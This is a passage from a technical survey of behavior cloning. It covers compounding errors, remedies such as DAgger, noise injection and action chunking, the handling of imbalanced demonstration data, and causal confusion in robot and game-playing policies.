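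The proof relies on a gap in the data. It uses two systems with two-dimensional states, each with its own expert. In the relevant part of the state space, the first coordinate is zero throughout the demonstrations, and the recordings from the two systems are identical. A clone can learn how the expert responds to the second coordinate but not to the first. In one version of the construction, let $a$ be the strength of the clone's response to a small deviation $x$ in the first coordinate. Once the clone has copied the recorded response, the deviation becomes $(1.5 + a)x$ at the next step in one system and $(a - 0.875)x$ in the other.

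Setting $a = -1.5$ removes the deviation at once in the first system but more than doubles it at every step in the second. The clone can't distinguish the two systems, so it needs one response for both, and even the best compromise, $a = -0.3125$, makes the deviation grow by about 19% per step in each. The deviation starts elsewhere in the state space, where the expert's behaviour is hard to learn exactly and a small error pushes the first coordinate away from zero.

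Simchowitz and colleagues also ran an experiment on a system of this kind. During training, error on held-out recordings fell, but performance in rollouts got worse. Random actions did better than every learned policy, because the system settles on its own unless the controller disturbs it.

The result is worse if the system is unstable without the expert's control. In a state space with enough dimensions, the error can then grow as fast as $2^H$, up to a ceiling. This holds for any method that learns only from the expert's demonstrations, including methods that produce non-smooth policies or use the history of the episode. Better data can help, though. Ordinary cloning with smooth policies avoids exponential growth if the expert stabilises the system and the demonstrated states are spread out enough to reveal how the expert responds in every direction.

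### Labelling the states the clone reaches

Ross and colleagues' DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) collects the missing states by letting the clone make its mistakes during training. The first policy trains on ordinary demonstrations. It then acts in the environment while the expert supplies the right action for every state it reaches. These state-action pairs join the dataset, a new policy trains on everything collected so far, and the cycle repeats. In early rounds the expert can take some of the actions, so a poor policy does not fill the dataset with states that later policies will never reach.

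In theory, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to $\mu H$, at least one of DAgger's policies loses no more than about $\mu H \varepsilon_N$ plus a constant, where $\varepsilon_N$ is the lowest error rate that a single policy can achieve over the states from all the rounds. The proof assumes unlimited rollouts in each round and a strongly convex loss function. DAgger helps only if recovery is possible and one policy can learn both the normal behaviour and the recoveries.

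The first test was a racing game, Super Tux Kart, on a track the kart could fall off. A simple linear controller steered from small images, and each round added one lap, or about 1,000 examples. Cloning did not improve with more laps of human driving, because the laps were nearly alike and contained few recoveries. DAgger's policy almost never fell off after five rounds, and never after 15. SMILe, an earlier method that also trains on states the learner reaches, still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds.

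In *Super Mario Bros.*, the expert was a planning program that started its jumps well before each obstacle. The clone often got stuck up against an obstacle, where the expert never was, and more demonstrations did not help. DAgger reached an average distance of 2,980 on stages of about 4,200 to 4,300. This rose to 3,030 when the expert also took some of the actions, half of them in the second round and fewer after that.

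DAgger helped much less in a handwriting task, in which the model used its guess for each letter to help identify the next. Training with the correct previous letter gave 83.6% accuracy, and DAgger gave 85.5%. Mistakes had little opportunity to compound because a wrong guess changed only part of the next input, and the image of the next letter stayed the same.

DAgger's drawback is the work it requires from the expert. Spencer and colleagues note that people find it hard to give quick, accurate steering commands while something else controls the car. Jain, Mohta and colleagues (2025), in *A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR*, replace the expert's corrections with a search. Their system, SAILOR, trains two models on demonstrations and its own rollouts. One predicts the results of actions, and the other scores how closely those results resemble the expert's. A cloned policy proposes the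 next eight actions, the system tries out changes to them in the predictive model, and the robot carries out the first action of the best plan.

On a dozen visual manipulation tasks, SAILOR outperformed diffusion policies cloned from the same demonstrations. It still did better when the cloned policies had five to ten times as many demonstrations. This approach saves the expert's time, but the robot still has to practise in the environment and make failed attempts.

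### Adding noise to the demonstrations

Another way to record recoveries is to disturb the expert. DART, which Laskey and colleagues introduced in 2017, adds noise to the expert's actions during demonstrations and bases the noise on the learned policy's errors. The expert has to correct the small deviations this causes, so the recordings include the corrections. DART updates the noise over several rounds of data collection.

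Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, show that a simpler procedure can be enough. They add random noise of a fixed size to some demonstrations, leave the others clean, and collect everything in one round. The robot carries out the noisy action, but the recording contains the action the expert intended. The theory covers even systems that are unstable by themselves, provided the expert's control is stable and the dynamics and policies are smooth. The clone's total squared deviation from the expert's path is then at most of order $H/\sigma^2$ times its squared error on the mixed recordings, where $\sigma$ is the size of the noise, so the bound grows linearly with $H$ instead of exponentially.

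A clone's mistakes and the noise both affect the state through the robot's actions, so they tend to push it in the same directions. The noise therefore does not have to push the robot in every possible direction. The directions in which deviations grow fastest also receive the most noise, and therefore the most corrective examples. Clean demonstrations are also necessary, because noise shifts the average path and a clone trained only on noisy runs can learn that shift.

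Zhang and colleagues tested this on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. Adding enough noise greatly improved performance and matched the results of DAgger and DART, although the procedure never ran the learned policy. Noise of about 0.4 on each action, on a scale from −1 to 1, still helped when the recording contained the intended actions, but performance collapsed when it contained the noisy ones. On a simulated humanoid, the simple noise was more reliable than DAgger and DART, which could suffer from poor early rollouts or badly shaped noise. Disturbing a physical robot in this way may be less practical, especially for delicate hand movements.

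### Acting in chunks

*Action chunking* changes how the robot uses the policy, not the demonstrations. The policy predicts several actions at once, and the robot carries them out without checking the state in between. If the system is stable on its own, deviations shrink during the chunk, and the clone has fewer opportunities to respond to them badly. Zhang and colleagues prove that with long enough chunks, the total squared deviation from the expert's path is at most a constant times the squared error on the recordings, regardless of the horizon. The required chunk length grows only with the logarithm of the stability constants. The proof also assumes that the learned policy would be stable under the dynamics implicit in its own predictions, even if those dynamics are wrong. The exponential lower bound doesn't apply to chunking because the action no longer depends only on the current state.

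In a simulated tool-hanging task with 100 demonstrations, success rose sharply when the robot carried out slightly longer chunks of actions before looking again. The number of actions the policy predicted mattered much less. The policy chose target positions for the robot's hand, and a fast low-level controller moved the hand there, which made the system stable. On HalfCheetah, which has no such controller, chunking severely hurt performance.

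### When the expert has to step in

Spencer and colleagues divide imitation problems into three regimes according to what the model can represent and which states the expert visits. In the easy regime, the model can represent the expert's policy, and more demonstrations can bring its error to zero. They found that standard benchmarks fall in this regime. With 25 demonstrations, cloning scored 5,349 on a simulated walker, against the expert's 5,496, and 4,605 on HalfCheetah, against the expert's 4,487. They concluded that these benchmarks are too simple to reveal compounding errors. But Zhang and colleagues later found that noisy demonstrations helped a lot on a newer version of HalfCheetah, so whether a benchmark is easy probably also depends on the expert, the model and the amount of data.

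In the intermediate regime, called "Goldilocks", the model cannot copy the expert perfectly, but the expert sometimes visits every state the clone will reach. Let $C$ be the largest ratio, across states, of how often the clone visits a state to how often the expert does. Cloning then loses at most $\min(\mu H C \varepsilon,\ H^2\varepsilon)$. With $\mu = 1$, $C = 20$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $H = 100$ steps, this bound is 20.

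With a simulator, the learner does not need more expert data in this regime. Spencer and colleagues' method, ALICE, runs the clone in the simulator to find which states it visits, then gives more weight to the expert's examples from those states. If the weighted error is also 0.01 and the estimated ratios are accurate, the bound falls to 1. This analysis assumes unlimited data, but a real dataset may omit rare states, and reweighting cannot make up for the missing examples.

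In the hard regime, the model cannot copy the expert perfectly and the expert never visits some states. Spencer and colleagues conclude that the learner then needs repeated access to the expert, because the demonstrations do not show how to recover. The noise experiments suggest an exception, since an expert whose actions are disturbed visits states it would otherwise avoid. If random actions replace 5% of the expert's choices in the key-and-door task, about four demonstrations in 100 will show the robot failing to pick up the key at first and the expert going back for it.

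However, noise mostly adds states near the expert's usual route. An expert pushed off course by the noise turns back for the key straight away, so the recordings still almost never show the robot at the locked door without the key. A clone that walks on without the key can reach the door, and DAgger would then record what the expert would do there.

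## Situations shown too rarely

Ten of the 100 key-and-door demonstrations start in the east room. A clone that starts there has examples to copy, unlike a clone at the locked door without the key, but those examples make up only a tenth of its training data. How much this matters depends on how the training loss combines errors from the two rooms and how much of the policy the rooms share.

### How the loss weights each situation

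Divide the recordings into $k$ situations or tasks. Let $\rho_i$ be the share of state-action pairs that come from situation $i$, and let $L_i$ be the average loss on those pairs. The training loss is then

$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \rho_i L_i$$

Parekh, Nemlekar and Losey derive two results from this formula in *Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets*. They use a version of the loss that is zero when the clone's action probabilities match the expert's and positive otherwise. (If the expert always takes the same action in a given state, this is ordinary log loss.)

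Their weighted-average result is for a policy with a single adjustable number. Suppose the state is a number $s$, and the expert's average action in situation $i$ is $\theta_i s$. The clone has to use one multiplier $\theta$ in every situation. With a fixed amount of random variation around these averages, the part of the loss that depends on $\theta$ is proportional to

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} \rho_i m_i (\theta_i - \theta)^2$$

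where $m_i$ is the average of $s^2$ in situation $i$. At the minimum the derivative is zero, so $\sum_i \rho_i m_i (\theta - \theta_i) = 0$. Parekh and colleagues scale the states so that every $m_i$ is 1. The shares add up to 1, which leaves

$$\theta = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \rho_i \theta_i$$

If the expert's multiplier is 1 in a situation with 90% of the data and −1 in a situation with 10%, the clone's is 0.8, so the clone moves in the opposite direction to the expert in the rare situation. Without the scaling, each situation's weight is proportional to $\rho_i m_i$, so a rare situation with large values of $s$ can count for more than its share of the data.

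The other result holds for any policy. No term in the training loss is negative, so $\rho_i L_i$ cannot exceed $L$, and therefore

$$L_i \le \frac{L}{\rho_i}$$

In the key-and-door task, a training loss of 0.02 per step could mean a loss as high as 0.022 on west-room starts or 0.2 on east-room starts. Over 20 steps, a loss of 0.2 per step adds up to 4. If every east-room episode has that total, a robot that samples its actions has a chance of $e^{-4}$, or about 1.8%, of taking all the expert's actions. The same calculation gives 64% for the west room. These two worst cases can't both happen, because the east room's loss can reach 0.2 only if the west room's loss is zero.

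### When sharing does harm

The weighted average arises because two situations share one number. A table keeps separate action probabilities for each situation, so multiplying every east-room count by nine leaves that room's probabilities unchanged. The rare room's estimates are rougher, but its small share of the loss doesn't make them worse, and reweighting can't improve them. A large network that trains for long enough can come close to the same result because it can fit both rooms. As $L$ approaches zero, so does the upper bound on every $L_i$.

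So a small share does harm only if something stops the network from fitting both situations. The network may be too small. *Using Temperature Sampling to Effectively Train Robot Learning Policies on Imbalanced Datasets* (Patil, Belt and colleagues, 2025) reports that the smallest of three networks, with 3.1 million parameters, failed to generalise to any task when it trained on unbalanced data in the ordinary way. Training may also stop before the network has learned the east room, which supplies only about ten pairs in a random batch of 100. Or the inputs may not distinguish the situations, as with the coarse camera.

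Even with a training loss of zero, the network can also fail in unrecorded states, because the bound applies only to recorded pairs. Ten demonstrations leave many states in the east room unrecorded, and the network's actions there depend on what it learned elsewhere. In the west room, the robot walks east to reach the hall. If the network also outputs "east" in an unrecorded cell of the east room, the robot walks away from the key.

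Demonstrations of similar situations can also help with a rarely shown one. Parekh and colleagues point out that demonstrations of picking up a block on the left and right of a table contain useful information about picking one up in the middle.

### Taking demonstrations away from one behaviour

Parekh and colleagues tested the effect of unequal numbers of demonstrations in CALVIN, a simulated tabletop with a robot arm. In one task the arm had to pick up a red block on the left, in the middle or on the right. The balanced dataset had 21 demonstrations for each position. The unbalanced datasets had 9 for one position and 27 for each of the other two, which kept the total at 63. In the other task the arm had to open a drawer if a light bulb was on and move a slider if it was off. The demonstrations of these two cases were split either 15 and 15 or 20 and 10. They repeated the training ten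 times for each dataset and measured success over 100 rollouts.

In all five comparisons, the arm succeeded significantly less often at the behaviour with fewer demonstrations than after balanced training. The evidence was strongest for the drawer (p < 0.001) and weakest for the left and middle block positions (p < 0.05).

But the rare behaviour had fewer examples as well as a smaller share of the data, and either could explain the result. Parekh and colleagues then repeated the rare demonstrations until every behaviour had an equal share. According to their text, the resulting policies did about as well as those trained on balanced data, except when the block was on the right, where a switch often gets in the arm's way. That would make share the main problem in the other four cases. However, the caption to the same results gives the *unbalanced* policy as the comparison, and if the caption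 is right, repeating the demonstrations didn't help.

### Robot data with a long tail

Large robot datasets are often long-tailed, meaning that a few tasks have many demonstrations and most have few. *Beyond the Majority* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this on ten simulated tasks. The full dataset has 435 demonstrations, with 38 to 47 per task. The long-tailed version has 154, with 46 for the most common task and five for the rarest.

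Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) later used the same datasets in *Evidence-Guided Counterfactual Learning for Long-Tailed Robotic Policies*. Both groups trained MiniVLA, a small network that produces robot actions from camera images and a written instruction. The table gives success rates with the full dataset, then with the long-tailed one.

| Task | Demonstrations | Zhu and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
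|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl next to the plate | 46 → 46 | 78.9% → 56.7% | 56.6% → 68.4% |
| Bowl next to the cookie box | 47 → 28 | 78.9% → 60.0% | 78.2% → 49.6% |
| Bowl on the cookie box | 45 → 19 | 63.3% → 45.6% | 72.7% → 62.2% |
| Average of the seven rarer tasks | about 42 → 9 each | 42.9% → 14.8% | 51.5% → 32.5% |
| Average of all ten | about 44 → 15 each | 52.1% → 26.5% | 57.2% → 40.8% |

In both studies, performance fell most on the rarer tasks. With five demonstrations, neither group's policy ever put the wine bottle on the rack. But the long-tailed dataset is also about a third the size of the full one, so these drops combine the effects of imbalance between tasks and of having fewer demonstrations. A balanced dataset of 154 demonstrations, about 15 per task, would help separate the two effects.

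The most common task kept all 46 demonstrations while its share of the data rose from 11% to 30%, so its success rate should have risen if share were all that mattered. It rose by 12 points in Chen and colleagues' study, and they suspect that other tasks in the full dataset had interfered with it. (A rarer task, putting ketchup in a basket, also did slightly better on the long-tailed data.) In Zhu and colleagues' study, success on the most common task fell by 22 points, perhaps because the policy had been learning from the other bowl tasks. Both studies used the same task, demonstration counts and model, so whether tasks help or hinder one another probably depends on details of the training.

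### Falling back on the common task

Chen and colleagues also looked at what a policy does when it hasn't learned a rare task properly. They placed two objects symmetrically to the left and right of a container. The instruction named the object to move, and the two tasks were otherwise the same. They kept the number of demonstrations of the common task fixed and reduced those of the rare one, giving ratios of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 to 1.

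They then gave the policy the rare task's instruction and added up the probability of movements towards each object. If $P_H$ is the probability of moving towards the common task's object and $P_T$ the probability of moving towards the correct one, their score is

$$\frac{P_H}{P_H + P_T}$$

A score of 0.5 means no preference. As the imbalance grew, the score rose and the arm first moved towards the wrong object in a larger share of rollouts. Hiding the relevant parts of the image pushed the probabilities further towards the common task. When the researchers swapped which object was common, the preference switched sides, so the arm wasn't just biased to the left or right. As with the ten tasks, the rare task became scarcer as the ratio rose, so the test gives clearer evidence of the errors' direction than of their cause.

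Zhu and colleagues found evidence consistent with this when they split each rollout into approaching the object and doing the rest of the task. For the seven rarer tasks, the approach failed on average four times as often with long-tailed data as with full data. Among rollouts that got past the approach, the rest of the task failed 1.6 times as often. They conclude that scarce data mainly damages the policy's spatial reasoning. But the comparison exaggerates the difference, because the later stage failed at least 26% of the time in every one of these tasks even with full data, so its failure rate could not have quadrupled.

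Patil and colleagues came closest to separating imbalance from scarcity. They trained policies on simulated kitchen tasks, with 50 demonstrations of each rare task and either 300, 1,000 or 3,000 for pick-and-place tasks. As the pick-and-place data grew, ordinary training fell further behind a method that samples rare tasks more often. Since the number of rare demonstrations never changed, this is good evidence that relative imbalance can do harm by itself. The reason may be that every policy trained for 40,000 steps, so more pick-and-place data left fewer steps for the rare tasks.

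### Equal weights and temperature sampling

The most obvious remedy is to give every situation the same weight, $1/k$, by reweighting the loss or repeating examples. Each $L_i$ is then at most $k$ times the reweighted loss. With two rooms and a reweighted loss of 0.02, the loss in either room is at most 0.04.

Equal weights don't help a policy that is too simple to fit both situations. In the earlier example with multipliers of 1 and −1, they change $\theta$ from 0.8 to 0. The squared error in the rare situation falls from 3.24 to 1, but in the common one it rises from 0.04 to 1, and the clone no longer moves. Counting a demonstration more than once also adds no new information. To give the two rooms equal weight, each east-room demonstration has to count nine times as much as a west-room one. If the loss has the same variance in both rooms, the weighted average over all 100 demonstrations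 is as noisy as an equally weighted average over 36.

Some tasks need more weight than others. Parekh and colleagues compare throwing a ball at a moving target with dropping it into a large bin. Throwing is harder to learn and allows less error, so with equal weights the policy may overfit to dropping before it learns to throw. How common a task is in the data is also a poor guide to how hard it is. In one of Patil and colleagues' tests, the policy succeeded 12% of the time on the common pick-and-place tasks and 31% of the time on tasks with only 50 demonstrations. Reducing the weight on the common tasks in that test would take it from the tasks that most need improvement.

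*Temperature sampling* is a compromise between the original shares and equal ones. If task $i$ has $n_i$ examples, training draws from it with probability

$$p_i = \frac{n_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j n_j^{1/\tau}}$$

A temperature $\tau$ of 1 keeps the original shares, and a very high temperature makes the shares nearly equal. For the two rooms, with 90 and 10 demonstrations, the east room's share is 10% at $\tau = 1$, 25% at $\tau = 2$ and 39% at $\tau = 5$.

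Zhu and colleagues tried fixed sampling temperatures of about 1.3, 2 and 4 on their long-tailed data. The highest temperature raised the rarest task's share of the training samples from 3.2% to 7.9%. Average success was 25.1%, 25.1% and 27.1% respectively, compared with 26.5% under the original sampling. They attribute the small effect to the lack of variety in repeated demonstrations.

Patil and colleagues had more success by raising the temperature from 1 to 5 during training, slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again. They fine-tuned a pretrained robot model on four groups of simulated tasks, with 50 demonstrations per task in one group and 15 to 20 in the others. Average success was 76% with ordinary sampling, 77% with a constant temperature of 5 and 85% with the rising temperature. In one of the groups with 15 demonstrations per task, the constant temperature reduced success from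 74% to 63%, while the rising one increased it to 86%. They attribute this to the model first learning general skills from the common tasks and then specialising. A rising temperature also postpones most of the repetition until late in training, so the model has less time to memorise a handful of demonstrations.

The schedule matters a good deal, and nobody has explained why. On the kitchen tasks, success on rare tasks was 31% with the rising schedule and 24% when the temperature followed the same curve downwards, but on common tasks it was 12% and 17%. Raising the temperature in a straight line gave only 24% on rare tasks and 2% on common ones. The method also needs a fixed training length and a dataset already divided into tasks. (Balancing by action, or by how costly a mistake would be, needs different information and belongs to the next section.)

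### Making the rare examples go further

Repeating examples adds no variety, so Zhu and colleagues made new examples from old ones. Their Approaching-Phase Augmentation takes the part of a common task's demonstration in which the arm approaches an object, and replaces that object in the images with one from a rare task. The policy then trains on the edited images with the instruction to approach the new object. The recordings stop before contact, so it doesn't matter if the two objects need different grips, as a bottle and a bowl do.

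Chen and colleagues' method targets the fallback directly. For each training example, it hides the 10% of the image most relevant to both the instruction and the action, then has the policy predict the action again. It subtracts 0.3 times this second prediction from the first and trains the result, along with both predictions, to match the expert. The subtraction reduces the contribution of actions the policy would have chosen without seeing the object, so the policy has to rely more on what it sees. The extra training signal has no weight for the most common task and full weight for the rarest.

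In Chen and colleagues' tests on the long-tailed data, average success rose from 40.8% to 44.8% with the edited demonstrations and to 53.0% with their own method, close to the 57.2% with the full dataset. On the wine bottle and rack task, which had five demonstrations, the two methods reached only 1.3% and 2.4%.

### Weights that follow the loss

Another family of methods sets the weights during training according to how well the policy is learning each behaviour. The user or the algorithm picks a reference loss $L_i^{\text{ref}}$ for each one, and training solves

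$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{\alpha}\ \sum_{i=1}^{k} \alpha_i \left( L_i - L_i^{\text{ref}} \right)$$

where the weights $\alpha_i$ add up to 1. The algorithm alternates between two steps, increasing the weights of behaviours that are furthest above their reference and then training the policy with the new weights. Parekh and colleagues show that the weights settle when every behaviour is equally far from its reference. A hard behaviour therefore gets more weight than an easy one, but everything depends on the references. If one is too low to reach, its behaviour takes over the training. If it is too high, the behaviour gets too little weight.

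Re-Mix, an existing method, gets its references from a policy trained on the original, unbalanced data. Parekh and colleagues tried it with ten slider demonstrations and 20 drawer demonstrations. Success with the slider rose above the level reached with balanced data, but success with the drawer fell below it. In the block task, the middle position was rare, but the only significant gain they report is for the left position.

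With 100 good and 50 poor demonstrations of picking up the block, Re-Mix reduced success for all three positions. The reference policy had learned mostly from the good demonstrations, so Re-Mix moved weight towards the poor ones. A method that increases the weight of whatever it fits badly will favour bad examples as well as rare skills. Re-Mix also requires training two additional models, and it failed to converge on a toy problem from Patil and colleagues.

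Alternatively, Parekh and colleagues learn the references with *meta-gradients*. To find the reference for one behaviour, the algorithm takes a training step with the current data weights, calculates how a small change in each weight would have altered that behaviour's loss after the step, and adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. Data from other behaviours can keep some weight if it helps. The final loss becomes the reference, and the algorithm then solves the same min-max problem as before.

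In a block-picking dataset where a third of the demonstrations were poor, this method cut their weight to 6%, while Re-Mix raised it to 53%. This method did significantly better than Re-Mix for two of the three block positions, but the choice of method made no significant difference with the drawer and slider. On clean but unbalanced data, it was the only method tested that significantly improved all five behaviours.

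It is less clear that the method works for the reason given. The references should be the lowest losses the policy can achieve, but in the block task they were 1.5 for good demonstrations and 1.9 for poor ones, well above Re-Mix's 0.9 and 0.5. The benefit may have come from giving the poor demonstrations the higher reference, which is an easier target. Every method of this kind also has a limit, which Parekh and colleagues acknowledge. These methods equalise errors on recorded actions, but a small error that hardly affects a drop into a bin can ruin a throw.

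### Correcting recordings that misrepresent the expert

All these methods need labels for each example's situation or task. Seo, Lee and colleagues (2026) do without them in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Behavioral Cloning via Robust Stationary Distribution Correction*. Their method, DrilDICE, which they first published at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, is for recordings in which the actions are the expert's but the states appear in the wrong proportions. This could happen if a camera in one room records more often than those in other rooms. A clone's errors in an under-recorded room then barely affect the training loss, even if the expert goes there often, and the quadratic bound from the previous section no longer holds for the error rate on the recordings.

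DrilDICE prepares for the worst plausible proportions. If $\ell_\pi(s)$ is the clone's loss in state $s$, $d_D$ is the distribution of states and actions in the data and $d$ is an alternative distribution, it solves

$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{d}\ \sum_{s} d(s)\,\ell_\pi(s) - \alpha\, D(d, d_D)$$

$D$ measures how far $d$ is from the data, and $\alpha$ sets the penalty for moving away from it. Without further limits and with a small penalty, the worst case would put nearly all the weight on the single state where the clone does worst. DrilDICE therefore allows only distributions that some policy could actually produce:

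$$d(s) = (1-\gamma)\,p_0(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} T(s \mid s',a')\,d(s',a')$$

Here $p_0$ gives the starting probabilities, $T$ is the probability of moving from one state to another, and $\gamma$, a number just below 1, makes later steps count slightly less. The weight on a state has to come from episodes that start there or arrive from somewhere else. In the key-and-door task, $d$ can't put much weight on the key's cell without also putting some on the cells that lead to it. Each recorded example gets the weight $d/d_D$. The calculation uses the recorded next states, so unlike ALICE, it needs no simulator.

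Seo and colleagues first tried this in a small grid of four rooms. They limited the policy's flexibility because a table could have fitted the data perfectly, leaving nothing to correct. They then raised one room's share of the expert's data from 8.9% to 40%. The ordinary clone chose the right action in 26 of that room's 27 states but made mistakes in the other rooms. On a scale where the expert scores 100, the clone scored 88.5 overall and 55.3 in its worst quarter of episodes, while DrilDICE scored 95.0 and 80.2.

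A variant that used the best case instead of the worst scored almost as well, at 94.2 and 76.8. Both versions are restricted to realistic distributions, and that restriction probably produced most of the benefit in this grid. On simulated walking and running robots, the best-case variant did badly, while DrilDICE outperformed ordinary cloning in all 18 tests with distorted proportions. For a two-legged walker with half the data from each of two groups of states, cloning scored 22.9 and DrilDICE scored 73.7.

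The results were much weaker for HalfCheetah when the recordings came mainly from the middle or end of each episode. Cloning scored about 2 and DrilDICE less than 6. Even these datasets included a fixed proportion of complete demonstrations, and in the four-room grid Seo and colleagues added an example of every state. As with ALICE, the weights cannot make up for states the recordings omit.

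## Actions shown too rarely

Door openings, like pick-ups, make up only 5% of the recorded actions in the key-and-door task. This low share is a problem only if the policy can't tell the one state where the expert always opens the door from states where the expert did something else.

### How overall frequency becomes the fallback

Let $o$ be the policy's observation, meaning whatever it can make out of the current state. The policy that minimises log loss gives each action its frequency among the recorded steps with that observation. By Bayes' rule, the odds of opening against moving are then

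$$\frac{\pi(\text{open} \mid o)}{\pi(\text{move} \mid o)} = \frac{p(\text{open})}{p(\text{move})} \times \frac{p(o \mid \text{open})}{p(o \mid \text{move})}$$

The first factor is the ratio of the overall frequencies of openings and moves, 5% to 90%, or 1 to 18. The second is the ratio of how common the observation is among openings to how common it is among moves. A clear view of the door with the key in hand never accompanies a move, so the second factor is infinite and the overall frequencies have no effect. With a blank camera image, the second factor is 1, and the policy assigns 90% probability to moves, 5% to picking up and 5% to opening in every state.

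Most real observations are somewhere in between. Suppose that a blurred view of the door is six times as common among openings as among moves, and that the move is always a step forward. The odds of opening to moving are then 1 to 3, which gives opening a probability of 25%. A robot that always takes the most likely action will still never try the door, just as if the probability were zero.

### Rare actions in Minecraft

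An early test of this came from MineRL, a 2019 competition to obtain a diamond in the video game *Minecraft*, where players gather materials and craft them into tools for gathering better materials. *Playing Minecraft with Behavioural Cloning* (Kanervisto, Karttunen and Hautamäki, 2020) describes an entry that used only cloning and finished fifth out of 40 participants. The network received a small image and a count of the items the player was carrying. At each step it made ten separate choices, such as whether to attack, what to craft and what to place on the ground, sampling each one from the probabilities it gave the options.

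The human players attacked in 51% of the recorded steps and crafted a wooden pickaxe in 0.01%. Kanervisto and colleagues expected the network to predict mainly the common actions. They recorded three trained agents over 20 games and looked only at moments when the agent had the materials for a pickaxe. At those moments, the agents consistently assigned crafting one a probability of over 50%. The overall odds of crafting one were about 1 to 10,000, so the observation must have raised them by a factor of roughly 10,000. The item counts fed directly into the network's final layer, which probably made this easy to learn.

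The agents did much worse with the crafting table, which a player has to make and place before crafting most tools. They reliably gathered wood and made the table, but rarely placed it. Placing it was not the rarer action, since every option for placing an object made up at least 0.02% of the recorded choices, so overall frequency can't explain why the agents learned one action and not the other. One possible reason is timing, since a player may carry a table for a while before placing it, and the steps before look much like the step when the player places it.

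The agents' trouble with these few actions lowered their scores considerably. When Kanervisto and colleagues hard-coded the crafting actions, the three agents' scores rose by 30%, 37% and 92%, all statistically significant increases. During the competition, they had tried giving rare actions more weight and discarding examples that contained only common actions, but neither helped.

The mathematics suggests a reason. If every example of action $a$ counts $w$ times, the best policy changes from $\pi$ to

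$$\pi_w(a \mid o) = \frac{w\,\pi(a \mid o)}{w\,\pi(a \mid o) + 1 - \pi(a \mid o)}$$

The weight raises an action's probability only where that probability is strictly between 0 and 1, and it does so in every state that the camera does not distinguish. The coarse camera merges the key's cell with the two cells before it, so picking up has a probability of one third in all three. Moves are 18 times as common as pick-ups, so giving both the same total weight requires $w = 18$, which raises the probability to 90%. A robot that always takes the most likely action would walk past the key without the weight, but with it the robot stops two cells short and keeps trying to pick up a key that isn't there until the episode ends. A camera sharp enough to distinguish the three cells would fix both problems.

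### Balancing by type of action

Developers still balance data by action. In *Player-1*, Ouyang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two models to play video games from screenshots with a keyboard and mouse. The left mouse button made up less than 1% of valid inputs in the original recordings, although a player may need it to attack or select something. Ouyang and colleagues considered the variety of actions when they chose 6,044 recordings from 172 games, then also balanced the sampling.

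The recorded turns were sorted into nine overlapping pools, such as turns with a key press, turns with a click, and turns with both. A tenth pool holds everything else, including waiting. Each training draw picks a pool and then a random turn from it. The first nine pools are equally likely to be picked, and the tenth is a tenth as likely as each of them. In four of the nine pools every turn includes a click, so at least about 44% of draws do too.

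Ouyang and colleagues report no comparison without this sampling, so its contribution is unknown. After cloning with it, success on 300 *Minecraft* tasks rose from 9.2% to 10.5% for the smaller model and from 7.8% to 23.4% for the larger one. Reinforcement learning in 16 purpose-built games then raised these rates to 38.3% and 41.0%.

A separate comparison tested cloning as a whole. On 100 of the tasks, the smaller model reached 51.7% when reinforcement learning followed cloning, but only 16.7% when reinforcement learning started from the original model. This fits the idea that cloning helps by getting the necessary actions into the rollouts, where reinforcement learning can reward them. A run with ordinary sampling would be needed to tell whether the balancing contributed to the improvement.

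### When the last action predicts the next one

In fast control tasks, the rare event is often a *change* of action. *Game-TARS* (2025), which describes a game-playing model from ByteDance, reports that over 90% of recorded steps repeat the previous action. A policy that receives its previous action as input can therefore match over 90% of the recorded steps by repeating that action and ignoring the screen. In a rollout, this can lead to failures like that of the self-driving car in the section on compounding mistakes, which brakes once by mistake and then keeps braking.

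The cue can also be indirect. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives an example in which the camera image includes a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on, although the light is a result of braking. On the road, the light is off when a pedestrian appears, so the network doesn't brake.

De Haan and colleagues tested the effect in five standard tasks, including the video game *Pong* and a simulated hopping robot. They added the previous action to the policy's input, either as an extra number or as a symbol on the screen. All the policies had almost no error on held-out recordings, but those with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to reach the same reward, or never reached it. In *Pong*, the extra input reduced the loss on held-out recordings but also reduced the score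 in the game.

De Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in earlier driving experiments by Wang and colleagues. A network that received the car's past positions predicted the recordings better than one without them, but it drove about half as far (145 against 269) and had about twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4). Testing on held-out recordings can't expose the problem, because the previous action in them is still the expert's and so still predicts the next one well.

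A related failure occurs when cars need to start moving. In recordings of city driving, a car that is standing still, for example at a red light, nearly always stays still at the next time step. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) trained a network that received a camera image and the car's speed, and it learned to associate low speed with not accelerating. In a simulated town, some cars stopped and never started again, which the paper calls the *inertia problem*.

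When Codevilla and colleagues trained on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving, the share of episodes that failed through inertia grew with the amount of data. In most conditions, training on 10 hours gave the best overall results. They attribute this to a lack of diversity, since all the driving came from one town and the extra hours added mostly familiar behaviour. *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (2026) still lists smaller datasets beating larger ones among the method's unexplained results, so this explanation is not settled.

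More data doesn't always have this effect. In *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026) found that more data and deeper networks made policies rely more on the real causes of the expert's actions in a simple test problem. They found similar trends in game-playing models with up to 1.2 billion parameters, trained on over 8,300 hours of human play from many 3D games. A larger and more varied dataset may contain more moments when copying the last action is wrong, but the two studies differ in too many ways to tell whether this explains their different results.

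### Reducing the copying

The simplest remedy is to leave out the cue. Kanervisto and colleagues gave their *Minecraft* agents no past frames because these had made the agents worse in internal tests. This won't work for tasks that need memory. As a compromise, *BPP* (2026) gives a robot's policy only a few important past frames.

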